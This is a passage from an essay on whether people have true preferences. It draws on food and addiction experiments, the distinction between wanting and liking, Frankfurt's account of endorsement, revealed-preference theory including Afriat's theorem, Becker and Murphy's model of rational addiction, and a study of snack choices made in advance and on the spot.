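People ate more of the ultra-processed food by calories, but less of it by weight. *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, a later analysis of Hall's data, reports that the unprocessed meals people put together were 57 per cent heavier than the ultra-processed ones. People had filled up on fruit and vegetables. Hall and colleagues also found that people ate almost the same amount of protein on both diets. One hypothesis is that people eat until they have had enough protein, so they eat more when protein makes up a smaller share of their food. Hall and colleagues estimate that this could explain at most about half of the difference in calories.

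So an observer could describe the volunteers as wanting rich food, or as wanting a certain amount of protein and eating the rest along the way. Steiner has this kind of choice between models in mind. But the two descriptions predict different things, so some disagreements about what people want, including this one, are ordinary scientific questions. If the researchers added protein to the ultra-processed meals and people then ate less, that would count in favour of the protein hypothesis.

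Hall has since run a second trial to separate the possible causes. He described interim results from half the participants in an interview with Bonnie Liebman for *Nutrition Action*. When the ultra-processed meals were dense in calories and included many foods that combined, say, fat with sugar or fat with salt, participants ate about 1,000 more calories a day than on a minimally processed diet. They did not overeat on ultra-processed meals with neither feature. If the final results agree, much of what looks like an appetite for processed food is a response to a few properties of the meals.

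All these trials change the food on offer, which is not strictly a change of context. Nadia may have one stable ranking and eat differently because she is choosing from a different menu. A better test would give people different diets for a while and then offer everyone the same food. *The Influence of Ultraprocessed Food Consumption on Energy Intake in Emerging Adulthood* (2025) reports a trial of this kind, in which 27 people aged 18 to 25 spent two weeks on a diet that was 81 per cent ultra-processed and two weeks on one with no ultra-processed food. After each diet they had a buffet that included both kinds of food. In the group as a whole, the earlier diet made no detectable difference to how much they ate or to how much of it was ultra-processed. The 18- to 21-year-olds did eat more after the ultra-processed diet, but the analysis by age was exploratory. The trial gives the argument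 little support, though it is also weak evidence against lasting changes, because it was small and two weeks is far shorter than a childhood.

Cravings may be easier to change. For *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines* (2025), Dicken, Jassil and colleagues sent food to 55 adults in England, who were to spend eight weeks on each diet. People lost weight on both diets, but more on the minimally processed one. On that diet, their craving for savoury food also fell further, and they found it easier to resist a food they had said they craved. Yet they rated the flavours of the minimally processed diet lower. If Nadia reacted the same way, eight weeks of soup would weaken her craving for crisps without making her enjoy the soup as much as the crisps.

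This result is also tentative. The researchers measured many things besides weight, so one or two differences could have arisen by chance. Twelve people withdrew, all during the minimally processed diet or the break after it, so those who stayed may have been the ones that diet suited. But the trial suggests that a change of diet can reduce a craving even when the new food is less enjoyable.

### Wanting without liking

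Psychologists have separated wanting from liking more sharply in experiments on rats. Kent Berridge, of the University of Michigan, and his colleagues measure liking by watching the rats' faces, since rats lick their lips at sweet tastes much as human babies do. They measure wanting by how hard the rats will work for a reward or how strongly a signal of it attracts them.

In one experiment of this kind, researchers injected amphetamine into a part of the rats' brains involved in reward. Amphetamine increases the effect of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. When a cue for sugar appeared, the rats pressed a lever for sugar much more than usual, but they showed no more signs of pleasure than before when they tasted it. The extra dopamine had apparently made them want sugar more without making them like it more.

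In *Are wireheads happy?*, the blogger Yvain describes work from Michigan in which researchers disabled rats' wanting and liking systems separately. Rats whose liking system was disabled ate as much of a favourite food as before but stopped licking their lips. Those whose wanting system was disabled still seemed to enjoy the food but made little effort to seek it out. This is a popular account of the research. Lip-licking is also only indirect evidence of what a rat feels, so a sceptic could say that the experiments separate two kinds of behaviour but don't measure pleasure. Humans, however, can be asked what they feel, and many people recognise the split in themselves.

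Yvain's own example involves crisps. Most of the time he has no desire for Pringles, and he would name dozens of other foods before them if asked for his favourite. But after eating one, he badly wants another, although he doesn't think they taste any better than before. His opposite example is a novel he tried to write. He loved every second of the writing, but never got past the second chapter because he couldn't make himself sit down and start. In both cases, how much he wanted something didn't match how much he liked it.

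A 2013 experiment by Mike Robinson and Berridge suggests that wanting is more than a prediction of liking based on past enjoyment, so bad predictions may not fully explain Yvain's experience with Pringles. They taught rats that when a certain lever appeared, a squirt of extremely salty water would follow. The rats hated it and learned to keep away from the lever. The experimenters then gave them drugs that made their bodies short of salt, a condition they had never been in before. The next time the lever appeared, the rats rushed to it and nibbled it, though they had not yet tasted salt in their new state and had no pleasant memory of the salty water.

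The experiment shows that a change in bodily state can immediately reverse what an animal wants, without any new experience of the thing. It doesn't show wanting without pleasure, because animals that lack salt like the taste, so the rats would probably have enjoyed the salt if they had got it. It also seems wrong, at least for a rat, to call either attitude a mistake, since salt that was bad for it one day could be what it needed the next. As with Nadia's foods and environments, a single ranking could still cover both days if it included the state of the rat's body.

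Drugs of abuse may separate wanting from liking for much longer. Berridge and Terry Robinson, another Michigan psychologist, explain addiction as incentive sensitisation. On their theory, repeated use of a drug makes the brain's wanting system react more and more strongly to the drug and to anything associated with it, such as a needle or a certain street. Liking doesn't grow in the same way and may decline. The change can last long after withdrawal ends, which would explain why people relapse after months or years without the drug, when they no longer have withdrawal symptoms to relieve.

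If the theory is right, it answers the objection that the addict in Parfit's case is only avoiding pain. Someone could crave the injection without expecting pleasure from it and without suffering when it is late. But not every addiction has to work this way. Many people take drugs partly because they enjoy them, others partly out of habit or to avoid withdrawal, and some economists hold that addicts plan their consumption and judge it worthwhile. The theory makes it credible that an addict can want a drug far more than he likes it, but someone would still have to check how large the gap is in a given case.

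### Treated and untreated

Medicines can create wants too. Parkinson's disease kills cells that produce dopamine, and doctors often treat it with dopamine agonists, drugs that mimic dopamine. A minority of patients who take them begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively, sometimes with no history of doing so. The behaviour often fades when the doctor lowers the dose or stops the drug.

Suppose a retired teacher who never gambled spends his savings on slot machines within a year of starting such a drug. His family will say that the drug is doing this and that he doesn't really want to gamble. They have good evidence that the drug caused the want, but that alone doesn't show that the want isn't really his, because everything a person wants has some cause. Nadia wants crisps partly because of advertisements and salt, and the teacher's love of books may have come from an aunt. The family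 also can't simply appeal to how he is without treatment, because his disease lowers his dopamine and can leave people with little motivation to do anything. They might appeal to how he was before he fell ill, but then they have to say why that is the right period of his life to choose.

Other drugs reduce wants. Semaglutide, which doctors prescribe for diabetes and obesity, makes people less hungry, and a few small, early trials suggest that it can also weaken the craving for alcohol in people who drink heavily. Suppose it works for a man who has stopped at the same pub on his way home for twenty years, and after a few weeks of injections he walks past without thinking about it. Does he now see what he wanted all along, or has the drug taken away something he wanted?

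Most people would probably side with the untreated teacher and the treated drinker. So they can't be relying on a general rule that the natural state reveals what a person wants, or that the medicated state does. Wanting less isn't always more authentic, either. A patient with severe depression may want almost nothing, and when treatment brings back a desire to see friends, few would say that desire isn't the patient's own.

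A better explanation is that the drinker probably agreed to the treatment. Before his first injection he craved a drink but also wanted to be rid of the craving, and afterwards he is glad that it has gone. His two states disagree about whether to go into the pub, but in both he thinks the treated state should decide. We can therefore say that the treatment serves him well without privileging either state. The teacher's case is harder if his two states also disagree about which of them should decide. Before the drug he would have been horrified by the thought of gambling. On the drug he might say that he has never had so much fun and that his old self was timid. We can use the dopamine experiments to explain how he might have come to feel this way, but not to decide which of his two judgements to follow.

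### Endorsement

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt made meta-preferences about which desires to act on central to his account of personhood. He imagined two addicts with the same irresistible craving for a drug. The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants to take the drug and also wants not to take it, and he wants the second desire to determine what he does. The willing addict is happy with his addiction and would try to restore the craving if it began to fade. Frankfurt also described an addict who has no view about his craving and simply acts on it.

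Nothing about the strength of the craving distinguishes these men, and they might all enjoy the drug to the same degree. A brain scan that measured only wanting and liking could not tell a doctor which of them would welcome treatment. Endorsement therefore has to go in a column of its own:

| Case | Wanting | Liking | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia enjoys her crisps and is content to eat them | yes | yes | yes |
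| Nadia enjoys her crisps but wishes she didn't want them | yes | yes | no |
| Yvain and his unwritten novel | hardly any | yes | probably yes |
| The man who visits a depressed acquaintance with a sinking heart | no | no | yes |
| Parfit's addict, if he regrets his craving | yes | no | no |
| Frankfurt's unwilling addict | yes | yes or no | no |
| Frankfurt's willing addict | yes | yes or no | yes |
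| The gambling teacher, while he takes the drug | yes | perhaps | perhaps |
| The drinker on semaglutide, with regard to drinking | little | perhaps | no |

An observer can consult any column in the top row with the same result, but in most of the other rows the choice of column matters. If Nadia enjoys her crisps but wishes she didn't want them, correcting her preferences by pleasure leaves the crisps at the top of her ranking, while correcting them by endorsement moves the crisps down. Wanting in the psychologists' sense is also narrower than preference, as the example of the man who visits his acquaintance, from Heathwood's discussion of desire, shows.

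Endorsement does not clearly settle these conflicts, even though it belongs to the person and not to an observer. It seems disrespectful to contradict Frankfurt's unwilling addict when he says that the craving is not what he really wants, but his rejection of the craving is also an attitude he formed in certain surroundings. Suppose someone raised in a very strict household feels guilty whenever she enjoys a glass of wine, and wishes she did not enjoy it. She endorses abstinence, but we may suspect that her upbringing has cut her off from a harmless pleasure. If we side with her enjoyment, we are using liking to correct endorsement, whereas we let the addict's endorsement overrule his craving.

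She could also reflect on the guilt, but she will do so either at home with her parents or among friends who drink. If she reaches the same verdict in both places, she has a stronger claim that it is what she really wants. If the verdicts differ, anyone who says only one counts needs a reason independent of both.

The evidence on food and drugs therefore gives the environment argument a firmer basis than the story about Nadia's childhoods. Early experience can change what infants like, a new diet may weaken cravings, and a drug can make people want things they never wanted before. Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks, particularly on food, where people may have the same preferences as before and be responding to different options. But the premise that apparent preferences vary with the environment doesn't depend on every trial succeeding. The split between wanting and liking also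 supports the premise that different corrections give different results, because removing every want that brings no pleasure would change different choices from removing every want the person disowns.

The argument also needs the premise that none of these corrections is privileged, which the experiments can neither support nor refute. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure is good for people, will say that liking is what counts and that wanting without liking is a malfunction. Someone who admires ambition may reply that people often care about things that are not especially pleasant, such as finishing a marathon or raising children, and that this is not a fault in their brains. Both can accept every result about dopamine. An experiment can show that the rats worked harder for sugar without enjoying it more, but calling the extra work a mistake assumes that enjoyment is the standard.

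Two readers of Yvain's essay disagreed in this way. One had read a fair amount of happiness research and gathered that a happy life would involve peaceful hobbies, long walks, and fewer big, stressful goals like a demanding career or children. She did not look forward to such a life, and said she would rather have what she wanted than what would make her happy. The other had read thousands of pages of the same kind of research and acted on it. He went for long walks, cared little about a career, and believed he was much happier for it, though he struggled constantly against wanting other things. He was astonished that she could know about this research and still choose differently.

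## Revealed preference and what it says about changed choices

Economists can sidestep this disagreement by looking only at what people choose, not at craving, pleasure or approval. The American economist Paul Samuelson started this programme in 1938. Earlier economists had explained purchases by utility, which they often understood as the amount of satisfaction a buyer felt, but nobody had found a good way to measure it. Samuelson wanted a theory of consumers based on prices and purchases, which anyone can check, instead of utility. If Nadia buys crisps when she could have had soup for the same money, she reveals a preference for crisps, whether or not she enjoys them.

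The programme is relevant to the argument from changing environments because it lets us check by arithmetic whether Nadia's choices in different surroundings fit a single ranking.

### The axioms

Testing whether someone's choices are consistent takes at least two purchases. Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference requires that if someone buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she never buys the other when she could have afforded the first. Suppose apples cost 1 and packets of crisps cost 2, and Nadia buys 1 apple and 2 packets. The next week apples cost 2 and crisps cost 1, and she buys 2 apples and 1 packet. She spends 5 each week, but the other week's bundle would have cost her only 4, so her choices violate the axiom.

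| Bundle | Cost in week 1 | Cost in week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 apple, 2 packets | 5 (she buys this) | 4 |
| 2 apples, 1 packet | 4 | 5 (she buys this) |

She could afford both bundles in both weeks but bought a different one each week, which violates the axiom.

If she always prefers more food to less, liking the two bundles equally can't explain her choices. In the first week, she could have bought 2 apples and 1 packet and had 1 left to spend on a third apple. She turned down that larger bundle, so she must prefer what she bought to 2 apples and 1 packet. The same reasoning about the second week gives the opposite ranking. The proof in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024) uses a weaker assumption, local non-satiation, which means that for any bundle, she would prefer some other bundle very close to it.

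The weak axiom compares two bundles at a time, so it doesn't catch a circle like Nadia's crisps, bread and soup, in which she never reverses a choice between the same two foods. According to *Remarks on the Afriat's theorem and the Monge-Kantorovich problem* (2013), Houthakker later introduced a strong axiom, which excludes circles. The generalised axiom also excludes them but allows ties. Write *p*ₜ for the prices on occasion *t* and *x*ₜ for the bundle Nadia buys then, so that *p*ₜ·*x*ₛ is what *x*ₛ would have cost at those prices. She directly reveals that she likes *x*ₜ at least as much as *x*ₛ if *p*ₜ·*x*ₜ ≥ *p*ₜ·*x*ₛ. The generalised axiom holds if, whenever a chain of such comparisons leads from *x*ₜ to *x*ₛ, *x*ₜ is not strictly cheaper than *x*ₛ at prices *p*ₛ.

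### Afriat's theorem

In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that this axiom is all one needs. His theorem applies to a finite list of purchases, each with the prices at the time. If the list satisfies the generalised axiom, some utility function fits it, and if the list breaks the axiom, none does (apart from trivial ones, such as a function that ranks everything level). A function fits if it gives every bundle Nadia bought a number at least as high as that of any other bundle she could have afforded. As *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) points out, one can always choose a function that is increasing, continuous and concave, although the axiom mentions none of these properties. (Concave means, roughly, that each further packet adds no more than the last.)

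To build the function, one looks for a number *u*ₜ for each purchase and a positive number λₜ, which works as the value of an extra unit of money on that occasion, such that for every pair of purchases

*u*ₛ ≤ *u*ₜ + λₜ(*p*ₜ·*x*ₛ − *p*ₜ·*x*ₜ).

For Nadia's two weeks, the bracket is 4 − 5 = −1 both times, so *u*₂ would have to be smaller than *u*₁ and *u*₁ smaller than *u*₂, which is impossible.

Now suppose she had bought 3 apples and 1 packet in the first week, and 1 apple and 3 packets in the second. She still spends 5 each week, but each bundle would have cost 7 in the other week, so she never turned down one for the other and the axiom holds. The bracket is now 7 − 5 = 2. With both λs set at 1, any *u*₁ and *u*₂ that differ by no more than 2 will do. Write *a* for apples and *c* for packets. Choosing *u*₁ = 1 and *u*₂ = 0 gives the function

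*U*(*a*, *c*) = the smaller of *a* + 2*c* − 4 and 2*a* + *c* − 5,

and choosing *u*₁ = 0 and *u*₂ = 1 gives

*V*(*a*, *c*) = the smaller of *a* + 2*c* − 5 and 2*a* + *c* − 4.

Both functions fit both purchases, but *U* assigns 1 to the first week's bundle and 0 to the second week's, while *V* does the reverse. So Nadia's purchases are consistent with her preferring either the apples or the crisps.

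Some of this freedom is harmless. *Adversarial Radar Inference* (2020) notes that any increasing transformation of a function that fits the data also fits, because the numbers represent only an order. But *U* and *V* represent different orders. *Revealed Price Preference* shows more generally that if someone's purchases don't reveal how she ranks two of her bundles, some preferences that fit all the data rank the first bundle higher and others rank the second higher.

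This is weak support for the claim that Nadia has no unique ranking, because we just lack evidence. Someone could offer her both bundles at the same price and watch which one she takes, and more purchases will often narrow the gap in the evidence. But the extra purchases help only if her ranking hasn't changed in the meantime, and the argument from changing environments gives us reason to doubt that.

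### Two environments

In the original example Nadia failed the test. Suppose she made the first purchase at the shop beside her flat, under a large poster for crisps, and the second at a market in her parents' village. An economist can now say that there were four options and not two, namely each bundle at the shop and each bundle at the market. Nadia never turned down a bundle at the shop for one at the market, since she was only ever in one of the two places. Each place supplies one purchase, and one purchase can't break the axiom. It is easy to find rankings that fit. Perhaps at the shop she likes two packets of crisps with every apple, and at the market two apples with every packet. (In symbols, she maximises the smaller of 2*a* and *c* at the shop, and the smaller of *a* and 2*c* at the market.)

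Suppose a shopper chooses differently from the same foods at the same prices when only the description of her options has changed. Anyone who wants to infer her true preferences from these choices faces a dilemma. If the context is not part of each option, her choices are inconsistent and no ranking fits them. Counting the context as part of the option makes her choices consistent, but two occasions always differ in something, such as the weather or what she had for lunch. If every such difference creates a new option, anyone's choices are consistent and the theory rules nothing out.

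Some accounts fall between these extremes. Suppose Nadia makes ten purchases at the shop and ten at the market. An economist who gives her one ranking for each place can still be wrong, because she can break the axiom in either place, whereas one who gives her a separate ranking for each purchase can't be. It seems reasonable to prefer the account that needs fewer contexts, but that doesn't settle which contexts to use. Sorting the purchases by whether Nadia was hungry or full might work equally well, and the economist would then attribute quite different rankings to her.

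Even with the environment added, Nadia's purchases show only what she picks at the shop and what she picks at the market. They don't show whether she would rather be at the shop with crisps or at the market with apples, because nobody offered her that choice. The two local rankings are consistent with many different overall rankings.

### When two options are the same

Judging whether a person's choices are consistent requires a rule for when a difference in context makes an option count as a different one. Sen (1993) argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that this rule cannot come from the choices themselves. In his view, we can judge their consistency only by referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

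In one of his examples, a dinner guest can take the last apple in the basket or nothing, and takes nothing. If there had been another apple, she would have taken one. So she chooses *x* (nothing) from the set {*x*, *y*}, but *y* (an apple) from the set {*x*, *y*, *z*}. This violates the weak axiom and most similar conditions, because adding a third option reverses her choice between the first two. But her choices still make sense, because she likes apples and thinks it rude to take the last one.

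In an older example by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a diner picks chicken when the restaurant offers only chicken and steak, but picks steak when it also offers frog's legs. Sen explained reversals like this by what a person can learn from a menu. Here, the diner can infer from the frog's legs that the restaurant probably cooks steak well.

We can make the choices consistent in both cases by redescribing the options. Taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two, and a steak from a good kitchen is a different thing from a steak from a bad one. But we need to know about manners and kitchens to redescribe them this way. Another guest might make the same choices because she keeps losing track of what is in the basket, and we couldn't tell from the choices alone which guest was confused. This is awkward for revealed-preference theorists, who had hoped to do without such background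 knowledge.

The philosopher John Broome has proposed that two options count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Rudeness is such a difference, so taking the last apple counts as a separate option. The day of the week normally isn't, so a person who swaps her bundles every Tuesday is inconsistent even if she cites the day. The same presumably goes for someone whose choice flips when an experimenter merely rewords the question. With this standard, the theory again rules out some patterns of choice.

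Applying the standard to Nadia takes some judgement. Hunger seems to give her a reason to prefer food that is more filling, but the poster is a harder case. If she learned of a new flavour from it, it gave her a reason to buy crisps, but if it only made her mouth water, people will disagree about whether that is a reason. A hedonist might say it is, as long as seeing the poster makes her enjoy the crisps more. Whether Nadia has one ranking that mentions the shop or two rankings that conflict depends on which differences are worth caring about. So consistency can't serve as a neutral test of which choices show what she truly wants, though this is no objection to Broome if Sen is right that some outside standard is unavoidable.

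### Stable tastes

Many economists would look for something else that had changed before concluding that Nadia is inconsistent or has two rankings. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that tastes don't change capriciously or differ much between people. In their view, when behaviour changes, an economist should look for a change in prices or incomes, broadly defined to include the value of people's time and the skills and habits they have built up. For instance, Nadia may still have had crisps in the cupboard in the second week, which someone could check, or she may have taken the high price in the first week as a sign of quality.

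On this theory, people combine most goods with time and skill to produce what they want, rather than wanting the goods for their own sake. In one of the paper's examples, an hour of listening to music produces more appreciation for someone who has already heard a lot. Each unit of appreciation takes her less time, so she consumes more of it, for the same reason that people buy more of anything that gets cheaper. We can explain the increase without supposing that her taste for music has grown.

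Heroin works the other way. The user wants euphoria, and past euphoria makes further euphoria harder to get. Suppose one injection gives Nadia 10 units of euphoria at first but only 5 after a year. If she now settles for 8 units, she needs 1.6 injections. She uses more heroin and gets less euphoria, although she wants euphoria as much as she did at first.

A Nadia who grew up on soup would then have the same tastes as the Nadia who eats crisps, but would have learned to get more out of soup. We could likewise say that the babies whose mothers drank carrot juice had built up a capacity to enjoy carrots. But we could equally say that they had acquired a taste for carrots, and their facial expressions fit both descriptions.

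Stigler and Becker openly said that their thesis can't be proved directly, and that economists should choose between the two views of taste by seeing which is more useful. The thesis is a good working rule for economists, because people who say "her tastes changed" often stop looking for a cause they could have found. But its usefulness for research doesn't make it true of Nadia. It also keeps tastes stable by making them very general. If all she has ever wanted is euphoria, music appreciation and the like, her tastes alone don't settle whether she should have crisps tonight.

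### Rational addiction

Becker and Murphy (1988) turned the idea into a full mathematical model in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*. One can apply the model to the case in which someone injects Nadia with a drug and she then craves more.

Nadia's utility at any moment depends on how much of the drug she takes (*c*), how much of everything else she consumes (*y*), and a stock (*S*) that sums up the lasting effects of her past use. The utility function *u*(*y*, *c*, *S*) never changes. Taking the drug adds to the stock, which fades at a rate δ, so in the simplest version its rate of change is *c* − δ*S*. Nadia chooses the plan for the rest of her life that maximises her total utility within her budget, discounting future utility at a rate σ.

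A larger stock makes her worse off, so that the same dose satisfies her less than it once did, which is tolerance. It also raises the benefit of taking one more dose. Because Nadia foresees all this, the full price of a dose to her is the market price plus the value of the harm it will do her later. As her stock grows, another dose brings more benefit but also has a higher full price. She is potentially addicted if the benefit rises faster than the price, so that taking more now leads her to take more later. When the functions are quadratic, the condition is

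(σ + 2δ)α_cS > −α_SS,

where α_cS measures how much the stock adds to the benefit of another dose, and −α_SS measures how quickly the harm steepens as the stock grows. The left-hand side is larger for people who care less about the future, and for drugs whose effects fade faster.

If the effect is strong enough, there is a tipping point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of Nadia's stock fades each year, and her best plan is to take 0.6*S* − 1 doses a year, or none when that is negative. With a stock of 10, she takes 5 doses, which exactly replace what fades. With a stock of 12, she takes 6.2 doses and 6 fade, so her stock and her use both slowly rise. With a stock of 8, she takes 3.8 doses and 4 fade, so she gradually moves towards giving up.

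Before anyone injects her, Nadia's stock is zero and her best plan is to leave the drug alone. Becker and Murphy allow for events that add to the stock without any choice on the person's part, so suppose the injections raise hers to 12. Her utility function is the same as before, but now her best plan is to go on taking the drug. Their own examples are teenagers under pressure from friends and soldiers under stress in Vietnam, who use a drug for a while and build up enough stock to stay addicted afterwards. (They add that most of the veterans who had been addicted in Vietnam stopped after coming home.)

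The model also explains why people give up strong addictions all at once. When doses now and doses later reinforce each other strongly, moderate use is a poor choice. The best plan is to take a lot when the stock is just above a critical level, and little or nothing when it is just below. So a person who decides to quit stops abruptly and accepts a large short-term loss for a larger gain later.

So Nadia has a single ranking, in which she prefers no drug when her stock is low and the drug when it is high. This has the same form as "crisps at the shop, apples at the market", with the stock in place of the environment. But it is more than a relabelling, because requiring the stock to follow an equation has testable consequences.

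An addict who looks ahead should cut down today on hearing that the drug will cost more next year, whereas someone who ignores the future would not. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* finds earlier evidence for this prediction very fragile, but offers a new test using US state cigarette taxes that legislators had passed but that had not yet taken effect. Smoking did fall after the announcements. Chaloupka (1990), in *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, found that younger and less educated people behaved much more myopically than older and better educated ones.

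The tax result counts against the idea that smokers can't think past the next cigarette, but it doesn't show that they are carrying out one consistent plan. Someone who wants to quit but expects to keep failing might also smoke less when she learns that cigarettes are about to cost more.

Myopic smokers don't refute the model either, because it sets no upper limit on σ. Becker and Murphy count even a person who ignores the future entirely as formally rational, though they wonder whether the word is appropriate. (The 1977 paper was stricter, holding that stable preferences imply no discounting.) The economist Ole Røgeberg's *Taking Absurd Theories Seriously* (2022) criticises theories of rational addiction as unfalsifiable and based on wildly inaccurate assumptions. The charge of unfalsifiability seems too strong for the prediction about future prices, which could have failed, but it is fairer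 when applied to what the theory implies about welfare.

Critics object that addicts in Becker and Murphy's model ought to be happy, when real addicts are often miserable. Becker and Murphy answer that people often become addicted because something like a divorce has made them unhappy, and that they would be even unhappier without the drug. Røgeberg (2020) points out in *Addiction Classics* that, on this view, addiction needs no more attention from government than any other consumption. But Nadia's continued use shows at most that she ranks taking the drug above going without it, and the dopamine experiments give some reason to doubt that what people are most driven to take is what makes them least unhappy.

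A more serious difficulty is that addicts try to restrict their own future choices, by joining Alcoholics Anonymous or making it impossible for themselves to drink later. A person with a consistent plan has little use for such restrictions, because she already expects to do later what she now thinks best. Becker and Murphy treat a smoking clinic as a way to make quitting less painful, and they compare the smoker who says he wants to quit but can't with a single person who says the same about getting married. That may be true of some smokers, but it doesn't fit Frankfurt's unwilling addict, because a single ranking can't represent which of his desires he sides with.

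### Behaviour or state of mind

So far "preference" could have meant either a pattern in what Nadia chooses or a state of mind that leads her to choose it. Behaviourists about preference take the first view and mentalists the second. *Principle of Revealed Preference* (2008) illustrates the difference with choices nobody will ever make. A person can have mental preferences about what to do if he became emperor of Rome.

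On the behaviourist reading, it takes little to have preferences. *Adversarial Radar Inference* uses Afriat's theorem to test whether a radar system acts as a utility maximiser. A radar presumably doesn't want anything, but one that passes the test has a utility function in the same sense as a shopper who passes.

Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, argues that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference. He thinks its defenders have mistaken a reasonable demand, that economics be testable, for a ban on mentioning states of mind. His central objection is that choice depends on belief, so people with opposite preferences can make the same choice. In an example he takes from Francesco Guala, Vincent and Tony both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio, while Tony prefers Vesuvio but wrongly believes that it is closed.

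A mistake about probability can mislead an observer in the same way. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008) describes someone who watches a series of coin tosses and accepts a smaller prize in order to bet that the next toss will differ from the recent ones. It is much more plausible that she wants money and thinks the other side of the coin is due than that she has a taste for betting on change.

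Games raise a further problem. A player often decides on a move by thinking about what her opponent will do next, so she needs preferences among outcomes that only the opponent can choose between. Hausman argues that if preferring something just means choosing it, the player has no preferences about those outcomes, and one can't describe the game.

Thoma (2020) concedes to the mentalist, in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, that economists have to take beliefs into account when they describe the options a person is choosing between. For example, if Tony thinks Vesuvio is closed, it isn't among his options, so his eating elsewhere reveals nothing about how he ranks it. The concession is limited, because preference can still be a matter of what people choose, or would choose, from the options so described.

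Her companion paper, *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2021), opposes the common view that decision theory is a refined version of how people ordinarily explain each other's actions. Someone who prefers coffee to tea may still drink tea on the morning of an important meeting to keep calm. A ranking that holds on all mornings would have to compare entire situations, and Thoma doubts that people have mental attitudes to anything so detailed. Hausman replies that people's choices are no more detailed than their attitudes, since anyone watching could observe only coffee one day and tea the next.

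Hausman's reply about hypothetical choice is stronger. Since most options never come up, Thoma has to include choices that people would make, and these are not behaviour. Someone who predicts that Hausman would take toast over bran flakes if he believed he could have either is attributing to him a current disposition that depends on his beliefs. Hausman thinks that such a disposition is a mentalist preference. Guala agrees that preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs, but he thinks that very different things can underlie them, so they are neither mere behaviour nor necessarily mental states.

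Behaviourists also face the complaint that "she bought soup because she prefers it" explains nothing if preferring soup only means buying it. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that unifying many separate facts can explain them, even without citing a cause. In this sense, one ranking that fits a hundred of Nadia's purchases helps explain them. That is a good reason to look for a single ranking, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists.

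A behaviourist largely declines to ask which preferences are Nadia's true ones. She chooses crisps at the shop and apples at the market. Once somebody has fixed what counts as an option, one can ask whether a single ranking fits all her choices. But one can't ask whether the poster misled her about what she wants, because on this reading her choices aren't signs of some further preference that she could be wrong about. So if a behaviourist denies that Nadia has a unique set of true preferences, the denial follows from how they define preference and isn't a discovery about her.

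A mentalist, who takes preferences to be attitudes that cause choices, can at least ask whether Nadia's choices reflect her preferences. False beliefs can lead her to choose something she doesn't favour, and correcting for them gives better evidence of her attitude. But this shows only what she favours at the time, and Hausman allows that a real preference can be hasty or ill-informed. If Nadia favours crisps under the poster and apples at the market, she has both attitudes, and a mentalist who calls one of them her true preference needs a reason for choosing it over the other.

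## Whether choosing discovers preferences or creates them

A mentalist who asks whether Nadia's choices reflect her preferences assumes that she has preferences before she reaches the shelf. Many psychologists think she may have no definite preference between some options until she has to choose, and that she then works one out from whatever the situation brings to mind. Their main evidence is that people's choices depend heavily on context.

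Nadia's choice between two foods can depend on her bodily state, how far ahead she chooses, what else is on the menu, and how she is asked, for example whether the question is which food she would rather have or what she would pay for each. These influences need separate treatment. If hunger changes her choice, that may be because she has a settled preference for filling food when she is hungry. It is harder to find a settled preference behind a choice that changes with the form of the question.

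### Snacks for next week

In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) tested the effects of hunger and timing together. They offered free snacks to 200 people at banks, shops, a hospital and other workplaces in Amsterdam. Each person first chose a snack to receive a week later. The healthy options were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were crisps, nuts and chocolate bars. When the researchers came back with the snacks, they asked everyone to choose again. Each choice took place either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, when most people would be hungry, which gave four groups of 50.

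| When choosing ahead | When the snack arrived | Unhealthy choice, a week ahead | Unhealthy choice, on the spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| hungry | hungry | 78% | 92% |
| full | hungry | 56% | 88% |
| hungry | full | 44% | 82% |
| full | full | 26% | 70% |

(The figures in the last column follow from how many people changed their minds.)

Unsurprisingly, people wanted more crisps and chocolate for an afternoon when they would be hungry. But among people choosing for that hungry afternoon, 78 per cent of those who were hungry when they chose picked an unhealthy snack, compared with 56 per cent of those who had just eaten. The hunger they felt when choosing would be gone by then, so this looks like a mistake about what they would want.

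The effect of timing is different, because it appeared even in people who knew what their later hunger or fullness would feel like. Those who were hungry on both occasions, or full on both, still chose more unhealthy snacks on the spot than in advance. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. About seven in ten of those who had first chosen fruit switched to something unhealthy, while only about one in twenty switched the other way.

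A person with constant values could behave like this if she gave extra weight to the present. In the model the paper uses, the value of an option at the moment of choice is

*U* = *u*₀ + β(δ*u*₁ + δ²*u*₂ + …),

where *u*₀ is the benefit now, *u*₁ the benefit one period later, and so on. The number δ discounts each further period of delay, and β reduces everything that isn't immediate. Suppose β is 0.5 and δ is 1. An apple gives 25 units of benefit when eaten and 200 in the next period, and a chocolate bar gives 100 in each. On the spot, the apple is worth 25 + 100 = 125 and the bar 100 + 50 = 150, so she takes the bar. One period ahead, the apple is worth half of 225 and the bar half of 200, so she orders the apple.

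The snack experiment therefore shows that people want different things in advance and on the spot, not that they make up their preferences as they go. It leaves open which of these preferences an observer should trust. Later work suggests that the pattern is real. Sally Sadoff, Anya Samek and Charles Sprenger reported in 2020 that customers of two grocery delivery schemes also changed their orders when the food arrived. About half accepted an offer to bind themselves to their earlier order, but the customers who changed their minds most were less likely to accept.

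One detail in the Amsterdam results suggests that choosing can affect later preferences. Of the people who were full when the snack arrived, 82 per cent took something unhealthy if they had been hungry when they first chose a week earlier, compared with 70 per cent of the others. The earlier hunger could hardly still have affected them, but the earlier choice might have. However, the researchers noticed this only afterwards, and many participants felt they ought to take what they had originally asked for.

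### Decoys

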